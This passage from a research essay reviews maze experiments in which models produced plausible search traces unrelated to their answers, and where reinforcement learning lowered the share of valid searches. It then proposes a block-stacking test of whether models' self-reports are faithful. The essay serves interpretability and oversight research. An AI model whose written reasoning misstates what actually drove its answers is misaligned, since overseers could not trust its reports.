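Correct routes didn't always follow valid searches. On mazes like those in training, 97.7% of correct routes followed a valid search, but the share was only 81.1% for a model trained on more open mazes. In another experiment, the share fell from 93.2% on the easiest mazes to 51.8% on the hardest.

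That fall may not show that written searches become less faithful as planning gets harder, because the test requires every operation in a search to be correct. If a model gets each operation right 99.9% of the time, a search with 100 operations will be entirely valid about 90% of the time, and one with 800 operations about 45% of the time. The fall could therefore come largely from longer searches having more chances for an error. A valid search could also be unfaithful, since a model could write a perfect A* search without using it.

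Faithfulness failed more clearly in 7% to 8% of all responses, where the search followed the rules but the model then gave a different route from the one the search had found.

The most striking result came from training models on *swapped* searches, where each maze kept its correct route but came with the search from a different maze. The models learned to write searches unrelated to the maze they were given, and none of these searches was valid. The table shows how often models found a correct route after training with no searches, correct searches or swapped searches. The small models were tested on the kind of maze they had trained on, while Qwen3-8B trained only on Wilson mazes.

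| Searches in training | Small model, Wilson mazes | Small model, open mazes | Qwen3-8B, Wilson mazes | Qwen3-8B, depth-first mazes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0% | – | 99.7% | 78.2% |
| Correct | 79.9% | 56.2% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Swapped | 83.3% | 89.1% | 98.0% | 76.6% |

On Wilson mazes, the small model did slightly better with irrelevant searches than with correct ones, and far better than with none. The irrelevant searches can't have given it any information about the maze. They may have given it extra computation, as filler tokens do, or helped only during training. The experiment doesn't distinguish these explanations, because it compares models with different training and doesn't test how the same model does when it is prevented from writing out a search.

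As the researchers increased the proportion of swapped searches, accuracy dipped and then recovered. *Position* (2025), the group's paper arguing against describing such text as thinking, suggests that the benefit may come from a consistent pattern in the training data, regardless of what the text means.

### What follows for large models

These results show that text can look like a search and come before a correct answer without having produced it. A user who saw only a plausible search and a working route couldn't tell whether the search had produced the route. Rewarding correct answers doesn't necessarily fix this. When Valmeekam and colleagues used reinforcement learning on the model for open mazes, its accuracy rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of its correct routes with a valid search fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. The model for Wilson mazes didn't show this fall.

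These results don't show that the reasoning of large pretrained models is meaningless. The small models had never learned to use language, and the researchers trained some of them to write irrelevant text. Large models learn first from human writing, in which the working usually relates to the answer, and changing a number in their arithmetic often changes the result. Valmeekam and colleagues claim only that intermediate text needn't have a meaning that people can interpret.

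The content of the search also seems to have mattered in their experiment with Qwen3-8B, a pretrained model. Training on correct searches gave higher accuracy than training on swapped ones for all five kinds of maze. The gap was 23 percentage points on the depth-first mazes, where every correct route came with a valid search. They describe the results as largely consistent with those of the small models, because training on swapped searches raised accuracy far above the original model's 1.3%, but training on routes alone did just as well.

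### A direct comparison

There is almost no direct evidence on whether models report more faithfully on planning tasks than on single-pass tasks. The rhyme studies found plans but didn't collect self-reports, and the maze studies checked written searches but didn't include a comparable task that required no search. The agent studies didn't vary how many moves the agent had to plan. Lewis-Lim and colleagues, whose hint tests used multiple-choice questions, list planning tasks among those that still need study.

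A direct test could use block-stacking problems whose shortest solutions range from 1 to 16 moves. Each problem would offer two routes to the goal, for example by using either of two red blocks. Two things could influence the choice:

- *An obstacle*: an extra block makes one route longer. In longer problems, the model would have to look further ahead to notice this.
- *A note*: the routes are equally long, but the prompt mentions that a supervisor prefers one of them. The model can use this in a single pass, however long the plan is.

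After every solution, the researchers would ask the model, "What made you choose that route?" They would also need to match accuracy across plan lengths, because otherwise the model would get longer plans wrong more often. They could add irrelevant blocks to the short problems until the model solved about 80% at every length when allowed to write. Testing it without writing would then show which lengths are deliberative for that model.

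For the causal measure, the researchers would remove the obstacle or note and rerun the problem several times to see whether the choice changed. The score would be the share of influences that mattered that the model reports, minus the share of influences that didn't matter that it also reports. Suppose, with invented numbers for the 16-move problems, that the model mentioned the obstacle in 85 of the 100 problems where it mattered and 15 of the 100 where it didn't. The score would be 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.70. A model that mentioned the obstacle every time would score zero, because both shares would be 1.

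This measure works even for one-move plans, which have no written steps to edit. Editing wouldn't be enough even for plans with written steps, because Lewis-Lim and colleagues found that a model's reasoning can lead it to a hinted answer even when the hint doesn't appear in that reasoning.

For the predictive measure, the researchers could have other models predict which route the model will choose in a slightly different problem, then calculate Mayne and colleagues' gain. In another invented example, if reports of one-move plans raised the predictors' accuracy from 70% to 73%, the gain would be 10%. If reports of 16-move plans raised it from 70% to 88%, the gain would be 60%. If the predictive measure rose with plan length but the causal one didn't, the reports would be useful for learning the model's habits but wouldn't identify what had influenced its choices.

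The next table gives invented causal scores for three possible outcomes. In each pair, the first number is for obstacles and the second for notes.

| Shortest plan | Accuracy without writing | Supports the strong claim | Supports only the weak claim | Supports neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 move | 80% | 0.20, 0.20 | 0.20, 0.20 | 0.20, 0.20 |
| 4 moves | 76% | 0.22, 0.21 | 0.22, 0.20 | 0.20, 0.19 |
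| 8 moves | 12% | 0.65, 0.60 | 0.65, 0.20 | 0.22, 0.20 |
| 16 moves | 1% | 0.70, 0.68 | 0.70, 0.18 | 0.21, 0.19 |

This imaginary model starts to need to work through its plans in text somewhere between four and eight moves. Under the strong claim, deliberation makes reports faithful in general, so both scores should rise in that range. Under the weak claim, deliberation helps only with steps the model had to work through in text, so the score for obstacles should rise while the score for notes stays low.

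It also matters where the scores rise. If they climbed steadily between one and four moves, where the model hardly needs to write, the length of the plan would explain the rise better than the need for writing. Testing a stronger model that can solve eight-move problems without writing would help to separate the two explanations. Its scores should rise only after eight moves if the need for writing matters more, and at the same length as before if the number of moves does.

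In half of the runs, the researchers should also delete the model's working before asking the question. If the score for obstacles at 16 moves fell from, say, 0.70 to 0.25 without the working, most of the accuracy would have come from rereading it. The written steps could still be faithful, but the model would have shown little ability to remember its reasons without them.
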